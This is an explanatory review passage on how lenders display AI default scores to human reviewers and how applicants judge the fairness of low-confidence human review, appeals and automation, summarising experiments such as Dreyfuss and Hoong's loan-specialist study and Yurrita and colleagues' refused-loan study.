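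Now the bank tells her only whether the score is above or below 50%. Scores above 50% average, say, 75%, which is enough to convince her, so she approves every application above 50%, including those between 50% and 65%. The message is true and she understands it, but it changes her decisions because it groups the doubtful cases with clearer ones.

Pooling can also cause mistakes. Suppose another application looks so good to her that she would refuse it only if the score were below 20%. If the score is 10%, she would refuse the loan after seeing the exact number, but she might wrongly approve it if told only "below 50%", because that range also includes scores of 40% and 45%. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that the exact score is best for someone who combines all the information correctly. They also prove that a suitable two-category message is better for someone who doesn't, provided that the designer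 knows what the specialist thinks of the application.

A bank usually doesn't know that, so it needs one threshold for everyone. The starting point is the probability of repayment at which approving a loan breaks even, which follows from the payoffs in the same way as the invented lender's cut-off:

Break-even probability of repayment = *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

Here *L* is the loss from a default and *G* the gain from a repaid loan. Dreyfuss and Hoong call this point the AI-only boundary, because a person who has only the AI's score should refuse loans below it and approve them above it. If *L* and *G* are equal, the boundary is 50%. For the invented lender, the boundary is $4,500 ÷ $5,000 = 90%, which is the familiar cut-off of a 10% default probability.

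The threshold that works best when the AI decides alone may not be best when it advises a specialist who has also read the application. Raising the threshold slightly has two effects. Applications just above the old threshold now get a "no", and a "yes" becomes more convincing while a "no" becomes less so, which affects who follows them. At the AI-only threshold, the first effect barely changes profit, because the loans there earn nothing on average. The second effect is small if hardly anyone reacts to the difference between a threshold of 50% and one of 52%. If so, and if the cases in which specialists follow the message are typical of all cases, the best threshold is close to the AI-only one.

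This argument gives roughly the best two-category message for a bank that cannot see what the specialist thinks. Dreyfuss and Hoong ran an experiment to test whether that message works better than the exact score, which the argument does not prove.

### What 149 loan specialists did

The participants were US loan officers, underwriters and processors with an average of 12 years' experience. Dreyfuss and Hoong report 150 participants in the introduction, but 149 completed the study. After 10 practice decisions, each participant made 50 decisions on simplified versions of real applications to the lender Home Credit, in five blocks of ten with a different display for each block. Participants earned $0.10 for every correct decision. Since wrong approvals and wrong refusals reduced earnings equally, the recommended threshold under the theory was 50%.

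| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI score | 67.8% |
| Exact score | 69.8% |
| Whether the score was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the score was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether the score was above 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% message did better than the exact score by 4 percentage points, or about 3 points after adjusting for which applications each person saw. The exact score was not reliably better than no AI. Messages with thresholds of 30% and 70% gave results close to those without AI, so a simple message is not enough on its own. Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with the 50% message, about 3 seconds less than with the exact score.

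Approving every application would have been correct 66% of the time, and always following the AI, 82%. Even with the best display, the specialists were 8 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. They approved some applications despite a "no" from the AI and refused some despite a "yes". Men gained nearly four times as much from AI help as women, although the two groups did equally well without it. Less experienced specialists also gained more than their more experienced colleagues.

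When the specialists could choose a display at the end, 69 chose the exact score, 45 chose a two-category message, and 35 chose no AI. Those who chose the message would give up 3.8 cents of their 10-cent bonus per case to have it. Those who chose the exact score would pay 2.5 cents for it but, oddly, 3.1 cents for the message. Those who chose no AI valued the message at less than a cent and would have needed a small payment to use the exact score.

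Specialists often did not prefer the type of message that helped them decide most accurately. Only 31% of those who had decided most accurately with a two-category message chose one. When asked where they would set the threshold, many picked a figure above 50%. If a bank let its staff design the display, it might well get a worse one.

The experiment's results apply only partly to low-confidence review because the specialists had no relevant information that the AI lacked. Their best strategy was therefore to follow its recommendations. A reviewer who can phone an employer or request bank statements sometimes has good reason to overrule the model, and an exact score shows how strong that reason needs to be.

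The applications also covered the whole range of scores, and the message worked by grouping doubtful cases with clear ones. Under low-confidence review, the system has already decided the clear cases. The hypothetical lender's reviewers see only applications with default probabilities from 8% to 12%. If these are evenly spread, those "below 10%" have an average default probability of 9%, at which the expected profit is only $50, so the message gives a reviewer little reason to change a decision.

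Results from other tasks also differ. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite a concurrent fact-checking experiment with online participants in which coarsening was no better than full disclosure.

### Which studies measured understanding, trust and use

| Study | Understanding | Trust | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues, interviews | What people took confidence to mean | Reactions to imagined errors | Not measured |
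| Warren and colleagues, experiment | Not measured | Ratings of trust and accuracy | Not measured |
| Fregosi and colleagues | Not measured | Ratings of usefulness, an indirect sign | Accuracy, and response to right and wrong advice |
| Cau and Spano, loan approval | Ratings of how easy the AI information was to understand | Not measured | Agreement with the AI, accuracy and effort |
| *Why not both?* | Ratings and a nine-question test about the model | Ratings | Accuracy and self-rated reliance |
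| Li and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Accuracy, own confidence and reliance |
| Dreyfuss and Hoong | Not measured | Choice of display and willingness to pay, indirect signs | Accuracy and speed |

Only Warren and colleagues explored, through interviews, what people thought the score meant. In the other studies, a participant who used a score badly might have misread it, distrusted it or weighed it wrongly. Each problem would need a different remedy, but the results cannot be used to tell them apart.

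People's ratings of their own understanding can also be misleading. Participants in *Why not both?* said they understood the model's decisions better when its confidence was high, but a high-confidence prediction reveals no more about how the model works than a low-confidence one. On the nine-question test, people who had seen explanations were better at identifying the factors that mattered and predicting what the model would do. Those questions were about the model's reasoning and didn't test whether people understood what its probabilities meant.

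Agreement with a model is an equally uncertain sign of trust. People may follow a recommendation because they have no better idea, or they may reach the same conclusion independently. *Why not both?* raises this objection to earlier research that treated agreement as a measure of trust.

### Percentages, words, categories and reasons

Most people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, especially for health questions. A few found them vague because they weren't told how the chatbot had calculated them. In the experiment, percentages led to the least initial trust. Low trust is not necessarily a fault, because some of the answers were wrong.

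Verbal descriptions of confidence are easy to read, but people disagree widely about what "very confident" means. Categories such as "high" and "medium" have a similar problem unless the reviewer knows their boundaries. Fregosi and colleagues, who used categories themselves, note that some researchers have treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium.

Lenders already use categories. The German traffic light has three, and the systems that the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac offer to lenders give results such as "Approve/Eligible", "Refer" and "Ineligible". Dreyfuss and Hoong's results suggest that where the boundaries between categories are set matters at least as much as how many there are. A lender should base the boundaries on what its errors cost and tell reviewers where they are.

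*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) suggests that format matters less. In two large preregistered experiments, people who saw a well-calibrated uncertainty estimate decided more accurately than people who saw only a prediction, and the benefit was similar across different charts and types of information. This need not conflict with the loan experiment. Changing the chart may have little effect on people's decisions, while a yes-or-no message at the right threshold pushes them towards one decision.

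A display can also give reasons for the uncertainty, but the evidence that this helps is weak so far. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared an explanation of an AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, and no explanation. Participants reported almost the same reliance on the AI in all three groups, and their confidence in their own decisions was also similar, at 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale. They were more confident when the AI was more certain, whichever explanation they saw. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations made people more confident than the prediction alone did, but no more accurate.

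In Cau and Spano's loan study, explaining the recommendation itself had mixed effects. Listing the factors behind it did not reliably improve accuracy. Showing other participants how an application would have to change to get the opposite recommendation made them more likely to follow the AI when it was right, though they found this harder to understand than a list of factors.

Cau and Spano's reanalysis examined the cases that matter most for a reviewer, where the AI was both unsure and wrong. People who don't much enjoy effortful thinking copied the error about 28% of the time when shown a general summary of the model's rules, but 11% of the time when shown the factors behind the particular recommendation. Among people who do enjoy it, showing those factors instead of the summary raised the rate from 17% to about 24%. The result is based on only 133 decisions and is barely statistically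 significant, so it needs to be replicated before a lender acts on it.

In both loan experiments, participants worked from a fixed file, whereas a reviewer at a bank can respond to some reasons by requesting more information. For example, a reviewer who sees "only five months of credit history" can ask for bank statements, but one who sees "the expected profit is close to zero" doesn't know what to look for. A fair test of reasons would let reviewers request documents and then compare their decisions with what borrowers repaid.

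## Whether people judge low-confidence review to be fairer

The people in those experiments made decisions with a model's help, whereas a loan applicant only receives a decision and may know little about how the lender reached it. In 2023, Yurrita and colleagues tested whether low-confidence review seems fairer from the applicant's side. Participants who read that a bank employee decides the low-confidence cases rated the process no fairer than those who read that it was fully automated, but a right of appeal made a large difference to their ratings.

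### An experiment with a refused loan

The researchers recruited their 267 participants online, and each read one version of a short story. Kim applies for a loan on a bank's website and supplies ten pieces of information, including income, credit score and number of dependents. A few hours later, an email arrives with a refusal. The story had 24 versions (2 × 2 × 3 × 2), which varied four things:

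- The email either explained the refusal or didn't.
- The process was either fully automated or included low-confidence review.
- Kim had no right of appeal, could appeal to the same system with new information, or could ask a person for a completely new decision.
- The loan was for a house or for a holiday.

Participants then rated the procedural fairness of what they had read, meaning how fair they thought the process for reaching the decision was, apart from the result. For example, an applicant can resent a bank's refusal and still accept that the bank used relevant facts and treated everyone alike. Participants answered seven questions, which psychologists had developed for decisions made by people, on a scale from −3 to 3. The procedural fairness score was the average of the seven answers.

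| Question about the process | What affected the answers |
|---|---|
| Could Kim express a view? | Higher with a right of appeal, but still negative |
| Could Kim influence the outcome? | Negative with or without a right of appeal |
| Was the process consistent? | Slightly lower with low-confidence review |
| Was it free of bias? | Slightly lower with low-confidence review |
| Did the bank use suitable information? | Higher for the house than for the holiday |
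| Could Kim get the decision corrected? | Much higher with a right of appeal |
| Was the process ethical? | Higher if a person, not the same system, decided the appeal |

The researchers registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They did not register the analyses of single questions, so those results are exploratory and less certain than the results for the average.

### What changed the ratings

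Low-confidence review had no detectable effect on procedural fairness (F(1, 254) = 0.004, p = 0.95). The F statistic compares variation between groups with variation within them, so a value this close to zero means the two groups' averages were almost identical.

A high p-value alone doesn't show that an effect is absent, so Yurrita and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor. They found the data were 7.43 times as likely if review has no effect as if it has one, which counts as moderate evidence for no effect. A small effect is still possible, because with 267 people in two roughly equal groups, the margin of error is about a quarter of a standard deviation in either direction (a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average).

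The right of appeal had a strong effect, accounting for 14% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial eta squared = 0.14). The effects of the two kinds of appeal did not differ reliably.

Part of that effect comes from the questionnaire itself, because one of its seven questions asks whether the decision can be corrected. The right of appeal changed answers to that question far more than answers to any other. It had less effect on whether people felt that Kim could express a view. The average answer to that question was −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 when Kim could add information and −0.65 when a person made a new decision.

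The story also made the appeal more vivid than the review. In the appeal versions, Kim has already decided to appeal. In the version without an appeal, the bank doesn't allow a second look because it wants to handle applications quickly. The passage about low-confidence review describes the bank's general procedure without mentioning Kim.

The slightly lower ratings for consistency and lack of bias are at most weak evidence of an effect. The paper gives no test statistics for them and states that review affected none of the seven answers individually. Lower ratings would still make sense, because a bank that has employees read only some applications treats applicants differently, and an employee may be prejudiced.

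### Requests for more human involvement

At the end, participants could write what would have made the process fairer. Seventy-five of the 267 asked for more human involvement, including some who had read about low-confidence review and some who had not. Some wanted a person to handle borderline cases, and others wanted Kim to be able to talk to an employee. Thirteen thought a person should always make the final decision. One wanted a person to review every application, "not just the ones which have low confidence".

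These requests are consistent with the ratings, because the question invited suggestions and people can suggest more human involvement however much the process already has. Anyone in the fully automated group who asked for a person to check borderline cases was asking for roughly the process the other group had read about, but the other group's ratings were no higher.

Other participants saw advantages in automation. Forty-seven mentioned speed, and 39 thought an algorithm helps remove human bias. If low-confidence review raised some people's ratings and lowered others', the average could stay the same. The published averages cannot show whether this happened.

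### Whether anyone had reviewed Kim's application

Participants who read about low-confidence review never learned whether an employee had looked at Kim's case. A participant who assumed that the system was confident would conclude that nobody had read the file and that Kim was treated the same as under full automation.

In the versions with an explanation, the email said that Kim would have got the loan if the amount had been 5% lower, the income 10% higher or the credit score "Very Good". That sounds like a borderline case, and one participant thought a person would have "just let it slide". A careful reader might have inferred that the system was unsure and that an employee had made the decision. That inference might not have raised the rating, since the employee would then have refused Kim over a small shortfall.

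About half the participants saw no such clue. The researchers did not test whether low-confidence review mattered more to those who did. They have published their data, so someone else could check, but a clue does not inform participants as well as telling them what happened would.

No version gave a confidence score, the threshold for review or the share of applications that an employee sees, so the experiment can't show whether a number would have made the review seem more real. Participants may also have overlooked the review. They had to say what the loan was for in one attention check and choose a specified answer in the other, so neither tested whether they had noticed who made the decision.

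Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may think of a decision-maker as either human or not human. Because the system assesses every application first, participants may have seen the whole process as not human. In a preliminary survey, 10 of 58 participants said they would contest the use of AI itself, which gives this explanation some support. Low-confidence review would do little to satisfy these participants because the AI still decides the clear cases.

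### Partial and full involvement

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, ran an experiment with 1,598 people in the United States to test how much the extent of human involvement matters. Each participant read about one way of making decisions, applied to police searches, school admissions and the placement of refugees. The scenarios did not include outcomes.

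| How the authority decides | Average fairness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| A person always does their own analysis and also uses the software's | 5.20 |
| A person decides without software | 4.89 |
| A person usually relies on the software and sometimes does their own analysis | 4.84 |
| The software decides and nobody can override it | 4.64 |

The third arrangement is the closest to low-confidence review. The match is loose, because the story doesn't say what prompts the person to do an analysis, and the person can depart from the software's assessment in any case. This arrangement scored 0.20 points higher than full automation. The difference was statistically reliable when the three stories were combined, but not in the police or refugee story alone.

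A gap of 0.20 points is about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is within the loan experiment's margin of error, so the two results are compatible. Partial human involvement may make a process seem slightly fairer, but by too little to detect with 267 participants. Human involvement in every case had a larger effect, 0.56 points above full automation.

People also expected a person and software together to be the most accurate, which partly explained why they rated that arrangement fairer than a person alone. Full automation's low fairness rating remained after Hermstrüwer and Langenbach accounted for expected accuracy, so expected accuracy did not explain it. If loan applicants react similarly, they might still consider full automation less fair even if a lender persuaded them that its model makes few mistakes.

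Who the human decision-maker is also matters. In the police story, a decision by an officer scored 4.51 and one by software 4.50. The researchers suspect that trust in the police had fallen after cases of abuse and brutality. An applicant who expects prejudice from loan officers might likewise gain little reassurance from a review.

### Refusals and other people's cases

Kim's application always failed, and participants had no stake in it. Either feature might have hidden a benefit of review, because people may value a reviewer mainly when the result is good or when the case is their own.

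*Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Wang, Harper and Zhu, 2020) reports an experiment with 579 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers told them that an algorithm would judge whether they deserved a "Masters" qualification, which opens up better-paid work. Some read that the algorithm made the final decision, while others read that staff then considered its decision case by case. After correctly answering quiz questions about the process, each participant received a pass or fail, which the researchers had assigned at random.

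Failing lowered the fairness rating by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. Staff review raised it by 0.09 points, which was not reliably different from zero. People can therefore be indifferent to human review even when the case is their own, so the use of a stranger's case cannot fully explain the loan result.

The evidence for an effect of refusal is stronger. People who passed gave ratings roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points higher with staff review, depending on how biased the algorithm appeared, while those who failed gave ratings between 0 and 0.2 points lower. The difference between the two groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it was one of several comparisons that Wang and colleagues examined. If the difference is real, an experiment in which everyone reads about a refusal will underestimate how much people value review.

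These participants also could not tell whether anyone had reviewed their case, because the message with the result said that the algorithm had processed their work history and did not mention the staff. Their comments were divided in the same way as those in the loan experiment. One person wanted human oversight to make the process fairer, while another thought the process was somewhat fair because no Amazon employee could make an error.

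### A person who always makes the final decision

A later experiment by the Delft group that ran the loan study found a large benefit from human involvement. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used a different scenario, in which a city looks for homes that owners rent to tourists illegally. It was based on a system that Amsterdam had planned but not introduced.

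The researchers first interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. Many saw AI as an efficient way to sort through reports, but eight said civil servants could correct its errors. In an experiment, 223 people then read about one of two processes. In the hybrid process, AI flagged suspicious properties and a civil servant evaluated its output before deciding whether to warn the owner. In the automated process, the AI's output determined whether the owner received a warning. The descriptions also varied in the type of model and the source of its data.

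Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the people affected) and integrity (adherence to acceptable principles). The hybrid scored higher than full automation on all three, although the test for integrity was exploratory. The difference was largest for ability, where the type of decision-maker accounted for about 32% of the variation in ratings. Average benevolence was −0.49 for the hybrid and −1.68 for full automation on a scale from −3 to 3, so participants on average did not see even the human decision-maker as well-disposed towards owners.

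The hybrid process also scored 1.25 points higher on a single question about fairness. In exploratory analyses, ratings of ability and ratings of integrity could each statistically account for the whole difference. Ratings of benevolence did not predict fairness ratings once the analysis included the other two. This doesn't prove that seeming able or principled makes a process seem fair, because participants gave all these ratings in one sitting, and those who liked the process may have rated everything about it more highly.

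As in Kim's story, participants judged someone else's case, and the decision was a warning letter. The effect here was still large, so those features are less convincing explanations for the loan result.

Yurrita and colleagues offer two reasons for the contrast with earlier work. First, the civil servant in the rental story made the decision with advice from the AI, whereas the person in the earlier experiments mostly supervised the AI. Second, participants answered questions about the decision-maker before the one about fairness. They also had to justify their ratings of the decision-maker in writing, so they were probably thinking about the civil servant when they reached the fairness question. A diagram and a worked example had already made the civil servant's role prominent.

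The experiment did not compare advisory and supervisory roles, so it can't separate these reasons. The two studies also differ in setting, since a rejected borrower can try another bank but a property owner has to deal with the city.

### How the form of involvement changes the result

In *The impact of using algorithms for managerial decisions*, Nagtegaal (2021) asked 109 Dutch public employees how fair they considered decisions at work made by a person, an algorithm or both. According to Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's summary, employees rated human decisions as fairer for complex tasks that are hard to quantify, and algorithmic decisions as fairer for simple tasks. Ratings for a person working with an algorithm fell in between, but did not differ reliably from those for a person alone.

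Yurrita and colleagues' review of earlier research also reports that, for complex tasks, employees preferred the combination only when they could compare it directly with a human decision-maker. The review describes a person evaluating the algorithm's output, as the civil servant did in the rental story. Having a person do this therefore doesn't guarantee a clear gain in perceived fairness.

| Study | What the person does | Fairness rating |
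|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Considers each of the algorithm's decisions | 0.09 points above full automation, not reliable |
| Nagtegaal | Evaluates the algorithm's output | Between a person alone and an algorithm alone |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Sometimes does their own analysis | 0.20 points above full automation |
| Hermstrüwer and Langenbach | Always does their own analysis | 0.56 points above full automation |
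| Yurrita and colleagues, 2023 | Decides if the system's confidence is low | No detectable difference from full automation |
| Yurrita and colleagues, 2025 | Makes the final decision on flagged properties | 1.25 points above full automation |

The studies used different questions and settings, so the sizes of the differences are only roughly comparable. The largest gains came when participants knew that a person would judge the case independently. Kim's story did not include this information, so the best-supported explanation for the loan result is that the human review was partial and invisible. The evidence is still indirect, because no experiment here changed only whether participants learned that a person had reviewed the case.

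Also, most of the people who gave these ratings read about only one process, so the ratings don't show which process people would choose if a lender offered several.

The two Delft experiments may apply to different applicants under low-confidence review. An applicant whose case is reviewed gets a decision from a person who has seen the model's output, much like the property owner in the hybrid version, and may consider the process fairer if the lender discloses this. The lender also has to decide what to tell applicants whose cases are not reviewed. None of these experiments tested how people react to learning that nobody read their application because the model's confidence score was high enough for an automatic refusal.

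## What kinds of human involvement people choose

Two processes can get nearly the same fairness rating even if almost everyone would choose one over the other. Suppose every applicant rates review by a person a tenth of a point higher than full automation on a seven-point scale. An experiment in which a separate group rates each process will probably miss this difference, because ratings vary far more than that from person to person. But if the applicants could choose between the two, all of them would pick review.

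Choosing also makes people compare processes. Someone who reads about only one process has to judge it against whatever comes to mind, perhaps an ideal bank or a bad experience with a real one. A choice can require people to give up something, such as speed or accuracy, to have a human decide, which shows how much they value a human decision-maker.

When people have to choose between two processes, even those who hardly care must pick one, so a large majority may reflect a weak preference. Someone may also pick the better process while still considering both unfair.

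### Job seekers choose between hiring systems

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems each and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. In this conjoint experiment, the systems' features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected the choice.

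The descriptions stated who decides and what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejects (10%, 20% or 30%). They also stated whether the applicant gets an explanation, can ask for a human evaluation from the start, and can have a person re-examine a rejection, and whether an independent auditor checks the system for bias.

| Feature | Change in the probability of being chosen |
|---|---|
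| AI suggests and a person decides, compared with AI alone | +0.287 |
| 10% wrongful rejections, compared with 30% | +0.285 |
| AI screens first and a person decides, compared with AI alone | +0.257 |
| Re-examination by a person after a rejection | +0.156 |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | +0.129 |
| Explanation of the decision | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 |

Job seekers chose 32% of the systems in which AI decided alone and 60% of those in which AI made suggestions and a person decided. The difference, about 28.7 percentage points, is an average over all combinations of the other features, not the share of people who want a person to decide. Of the respondents who saw both kinds of system, 77% chose the human-decided ones at a higher rate, but each respondent made only eight choices, too few to measure one person's preference well.

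These job seekers therefore valued adding a person about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. In Kim's loan story, by contrast, human review of low-confidence decisions made no detectable difference to fairness ratings. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt offer two likely reasons for the difference: their respondents had to choose between options, and the descriptions specified who makes the decision rather than who supervises it.

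The need to choose is probably not the whole explanation. Respondents also rated how acceptable each system was, and the ratings put the features in a similar order to the choices (rank correlation 0.89). But respondents rated two systems side by side, so the direct comparison may still have influenced the ratings.

None of the hiring systems used low-confidence review. In the closest one, AI screens applicants first and a person decides among those who pass, so nobody looks at the applications the AI rejects. Job seekers liked this only slightly less (by 0.030) than having a person decide after AI suggestions. Some may have missed the difference, because the description they saw was only "AI screens applicants first, human decides".

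### Whether people want a person because machines make mistakes

If people value human involvement because it corrects errors, they should value it more when the system makes more errors. This is clearest for appeals. Of 100 qualified applicants, a system with a 10% error rate wrongly rejects 10, and one with a 30% error rate wrongly rejects 30. With three times as many wrongful rejections to correct, people should value the right to appeal much more.

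The error rate barely changed how much these safeguards affected job seekers' choices. The effect of an appeal rose by just 0.001 between the lowest and highest error rates, and the effects of a bias audit and of the option of a human evaluation were also nearly constant. All three changes were within 0.05, the limit the researchers had set for a negligible change before looking at the data.

People's preference for having a person decide did not grow stronger as the system wrongly rejected more qualified applicants. Compared with AI alone, having a person decide raised an option's probability of being chosen by 0.285 when the system rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. The drop at 30% is uncertain because a different statistical model found no reliable change.

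People may want a human involved partly for reasons other than accuracy, such as respect or the feeling that someone has considered their circumstances. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt cite older research in which people judged a process fairer if they could state their views, even when it was too late to change the decision. If so, reviewing only low-confidence cases would be a problem, because applicants with clear-cut cases may want respect just as much as those with borderline ones, and a more accurate model would not satisfy that wish.

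The experiment cannot confirm this interpretation. Job seekers may have doubted that an appeal would work at a company whose system makes so many mistakes, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system makes fewer mistakes than stated. Either belief could cancel out the extra value of an appeal.

The description gave one error rate for each hiring system without saying whether it was the AI's alone or included the person's decisions. If a system with a person involved still wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, that person is evidently not catching many errors, and there is little reason to value their involvement more. The lowest error rate was 10%, so the results also don't show whether people would still want a person involved if the system almost never made a mistake.

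People did not treat an appeal as a substitute for a human decision. If anything, job seekers valued an appeal slightly more when a person was already involved, although this result also depended on the statistical model. These data therefore give lenders no reason to drop their appeals process when they introduce low-confidence review.

### Two surveys that disagree about loans

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) report that most people accept human decisions on mortgages and fewer accept automated ones. They randomly assigned 777 US participants to a scenario about mortgages, hiring, health insurance or prison sentences. Each person rated how acceptable both human and automated decisions were. The mortgage decision was whether a borrower would pay a high or low interest rate, based on the risk of default.

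| Scenario | Human decision acceptable | Automated decision acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Health insurance | 49% | 48% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |

The two mortgage figures add up to 118.7%, so at least about 19% of respondents in that scenario must have found both arrangements acceptable. They might also accept a lender that uses software for some decisions and staff for others, though respondents weren't asked about that.

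Participants' reasons for wanting a person involved fit the case for low-confidence review fairly well. One mentioned "grey areas" such as young adults, immigrants and gig workers, who may lack a long credit history. Another pointed out that someone whose past looks risky may now be in a better position. In these cases, a reviewer could find information the model lacks. But a lender that selects cases by the usual confidence score may miss the applicants with thin credit files.

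Participants also saw drawbacks in human decisions, since a loan officer could be prejudiced, dislike a customer, have a bad day or feel pressure to meet a quota. Some considered software fairer because it would take emotion out of the decision and treat everyone equally. Others thought software would learn discrimination from past loans, and one wrote that "any final decision made by a machine is a bad decision".

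In a larger survey, a majority chose the algorithm. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, by the law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch, reports the choices of about 4,000 people. Each read about a decision on a coffee shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. They were randomly assigned a human or an algorithm to make the decision, told the cost, speed and accuracy of both, and allowed to switch.

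In the loan scenario, 58.4% chose the algorithm, compared with 56.4% for the gift card, worth $10 to $20, and 44% for the fine of several hundred dollars. Bambauer and Risch conclude that people want a person more as the stakes rise. The loan fits that conclusion poorly, since it surely matters more than the gift card but at least as many people chose the algorithm for it. Perhaps people want a person when they face a punishment and accept an algorithm more readily when they hope to gain something.

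The random initial assignment changed the algorithm's share by 20 percentage points. Of those who started with the algorithm, 62% stayed with it, while 42% of those who started with a human switched to it. A lender that offers applicants a choice will therefore partly determine the result by which option it makes the default. Good information weakened this effect. When the assigned human made many errors and the algorithm few, 72% switched to the algorithm.

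The two surveys may disagree partly because they gave respondents different information about performance. Bosri and colleagues asked for ratings without saying how accurate or fast each arrangement was. In the Brookings survey, 65% of respondents chose the human when they had no information about accuracy, but they split about evenly when the human and the algorithm were equally accurate. Respondents also chose the algorithm more often when it was faster (57%) than when it was not (48%).

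That explanation doesn't cover the hiring experiment, where job seekers knew the error rate and still wanted a person involved. But in that experiment, the person worked with the AI and added no delay or expense. In the Brookings survey, a human replaced the algorithm and might be slower or more expensive. The survey also dates from the Biden administration, and attitudes may have changed since then.

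When people can describe the arrangement they want in their own words, they often ask for a combination of AI and human involvement. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults about tasks that AI agents could do for them, including some in personal finance. Many were happy for AI to do much of the work as long as a person stayed involved or had the final say. But the survey was about help with people's own tasks, and they may want something different from a lender that is judging them.

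### Review before the decision or after it

Xia and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments on when people want a human to review decisions about a hypothetical bank loan. In the first, 295 participants chose between a bank whose staff review decisions before applicants receive them and one whose staff review decisions on appeal. Either an algorithm or a person made the initial decision, depending on the group. Participants preferred review before applicants received the decision, which the researchers attribute to distrust of algorithms.

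Applicants have reason to prefer an appeal because it puts no approval at risk, but earlier review also reaches people who would never appeal.

The better option depends on the reviewer and on how many people appeal. The table shows how many of 100 hypothetical borderline applicants would get a loan if the software alone would approve 60 and refuse 40.

| What the reviewer does | Review of all 100 before the decision | Appeal, if all 40 use it | Appeal, if 10 use it |
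|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses 20% of approvals and 20% of refusals | 56 | 68 | 62 |
| Reverses 5% of approvals and 30% of refusals | 69 | 72 | 63 |

Applicants are better off with an appeal under the stricter reviewer, even if few use it. Under the more lenient one, earlier review gets more people a loan unless most refused applicants appeal. A loan is not always good for the borrower, though, and a reviewer may help an applicant by stopping one that would have ended in default.

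Lenders have other reasons to prefer appeals. Xia and colleagues argue that reviewing decisions only on appeal costs less and preserves the algorithm's accuracy and consistency. They cite *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2022), which found that people were more willing to use an algorithm's recommendations if they could adjust them, but that the adjustments made the final decisions worse. This argument is strongest against reviewing every case. Reviewing only low-confidence cases limits both the cost and the number of decisions that reviewers could make worse, because the algorithm still decides the clear cases.

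In Xia's second experiment, some of the 974 participants read an explanation that earlier review could help them but could also harm them, especially if the first decision was already in their favour. Participants then marked their preference on a seven-point scale. The explanation moved people towards review on appeal, and its effect depended on whether an algorithm or a person had made the initial decision (F(1, 970) = 18.69, p < 0.001). This interaction was small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in answers.

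People may therefore prefer earlier review partly because they haven't thought about its risks. But the explanation covered only the risk of earlier review, not the drawbacks of an appeal, which requires the applicant to act and may take time. An explanation that covered both might have changed fewer minds.

The hiring results are consistent with Xia's first experiment, since having a person decide from the outset affected choices more than a right of appeal did. But when applicants had to request the person themselves, a right of appeal had a slightly larger effect than the option of a human evaluation from the start. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt also cite a 2022 experiment by Lyons and colleagues in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

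### What a withheld decision is worth to users

Sending a case to a person delays the answer. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) measured whether users think the delay is worthwhile when software detects hate speech on social media. A lender could in principle use their method to measure how applicants feel about being wrongly refused or kept waiting.

The researchers showed participants 40 posts from an invented platform, half of them hateful. For each post, the platform had decided correctly, decided wrongly or left the decision to a human moderator. Participants said how strongly they agreed or disagreed with what the platform had done.

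Half of the 136 people in the main study rated their agreement with each decision using magnitude estimation, which let them choose any number. For example, someone who gave one decision 50 would give another 100 if they agreed with it twice as strongly. The researchers then rescaled each person's answers to run from −100 to 100, which made them comparable between people while keeping the ratios.

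| What the platform did | Average value to users |
|---|---|
| Correctly left a harmless post alone | 36.32 |
| Correctly identified hate speech | 18.15 |
| Withheld the decision for a person | −4.82 |
| Wrongly identified a harmless post as hate speech | −16.69 |
| Missed hate speech | −28.08 |

Users thus minded a withheld decision slightly and a wrong one much more. By these figures, missing hate speech was the worst outcome, although the paper's discussion claims that users minded wrongful flagging more. Users agreed closely on how bad it was to miss hate speech. They disagreed about withheld decisions more than they would have by chance, so the average of −4.82 for those decisions may reflect the views of few users.

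These values can set a threshold for human review. Suppose the software estimates a 60% chance that a post is hate speech. If it decides alone, the expected value to users is 0.6 × 18.15 − 0.4 × 16.69 = 4.2. That is better than the −4.82 for withholding the decision, so the software should decide. By these figures, it should decide even at 50%, so no post would go to a person.

The result changes if users take correct decisions for granted and give them a value of zero. Deciding is then worse than withholding a decision at 60% confidence, where its expected value is −0.4 × 16.69 = −6.7, but better at 80%, where it is −3.3. The threshold for calling a post hate speech is about 71%.

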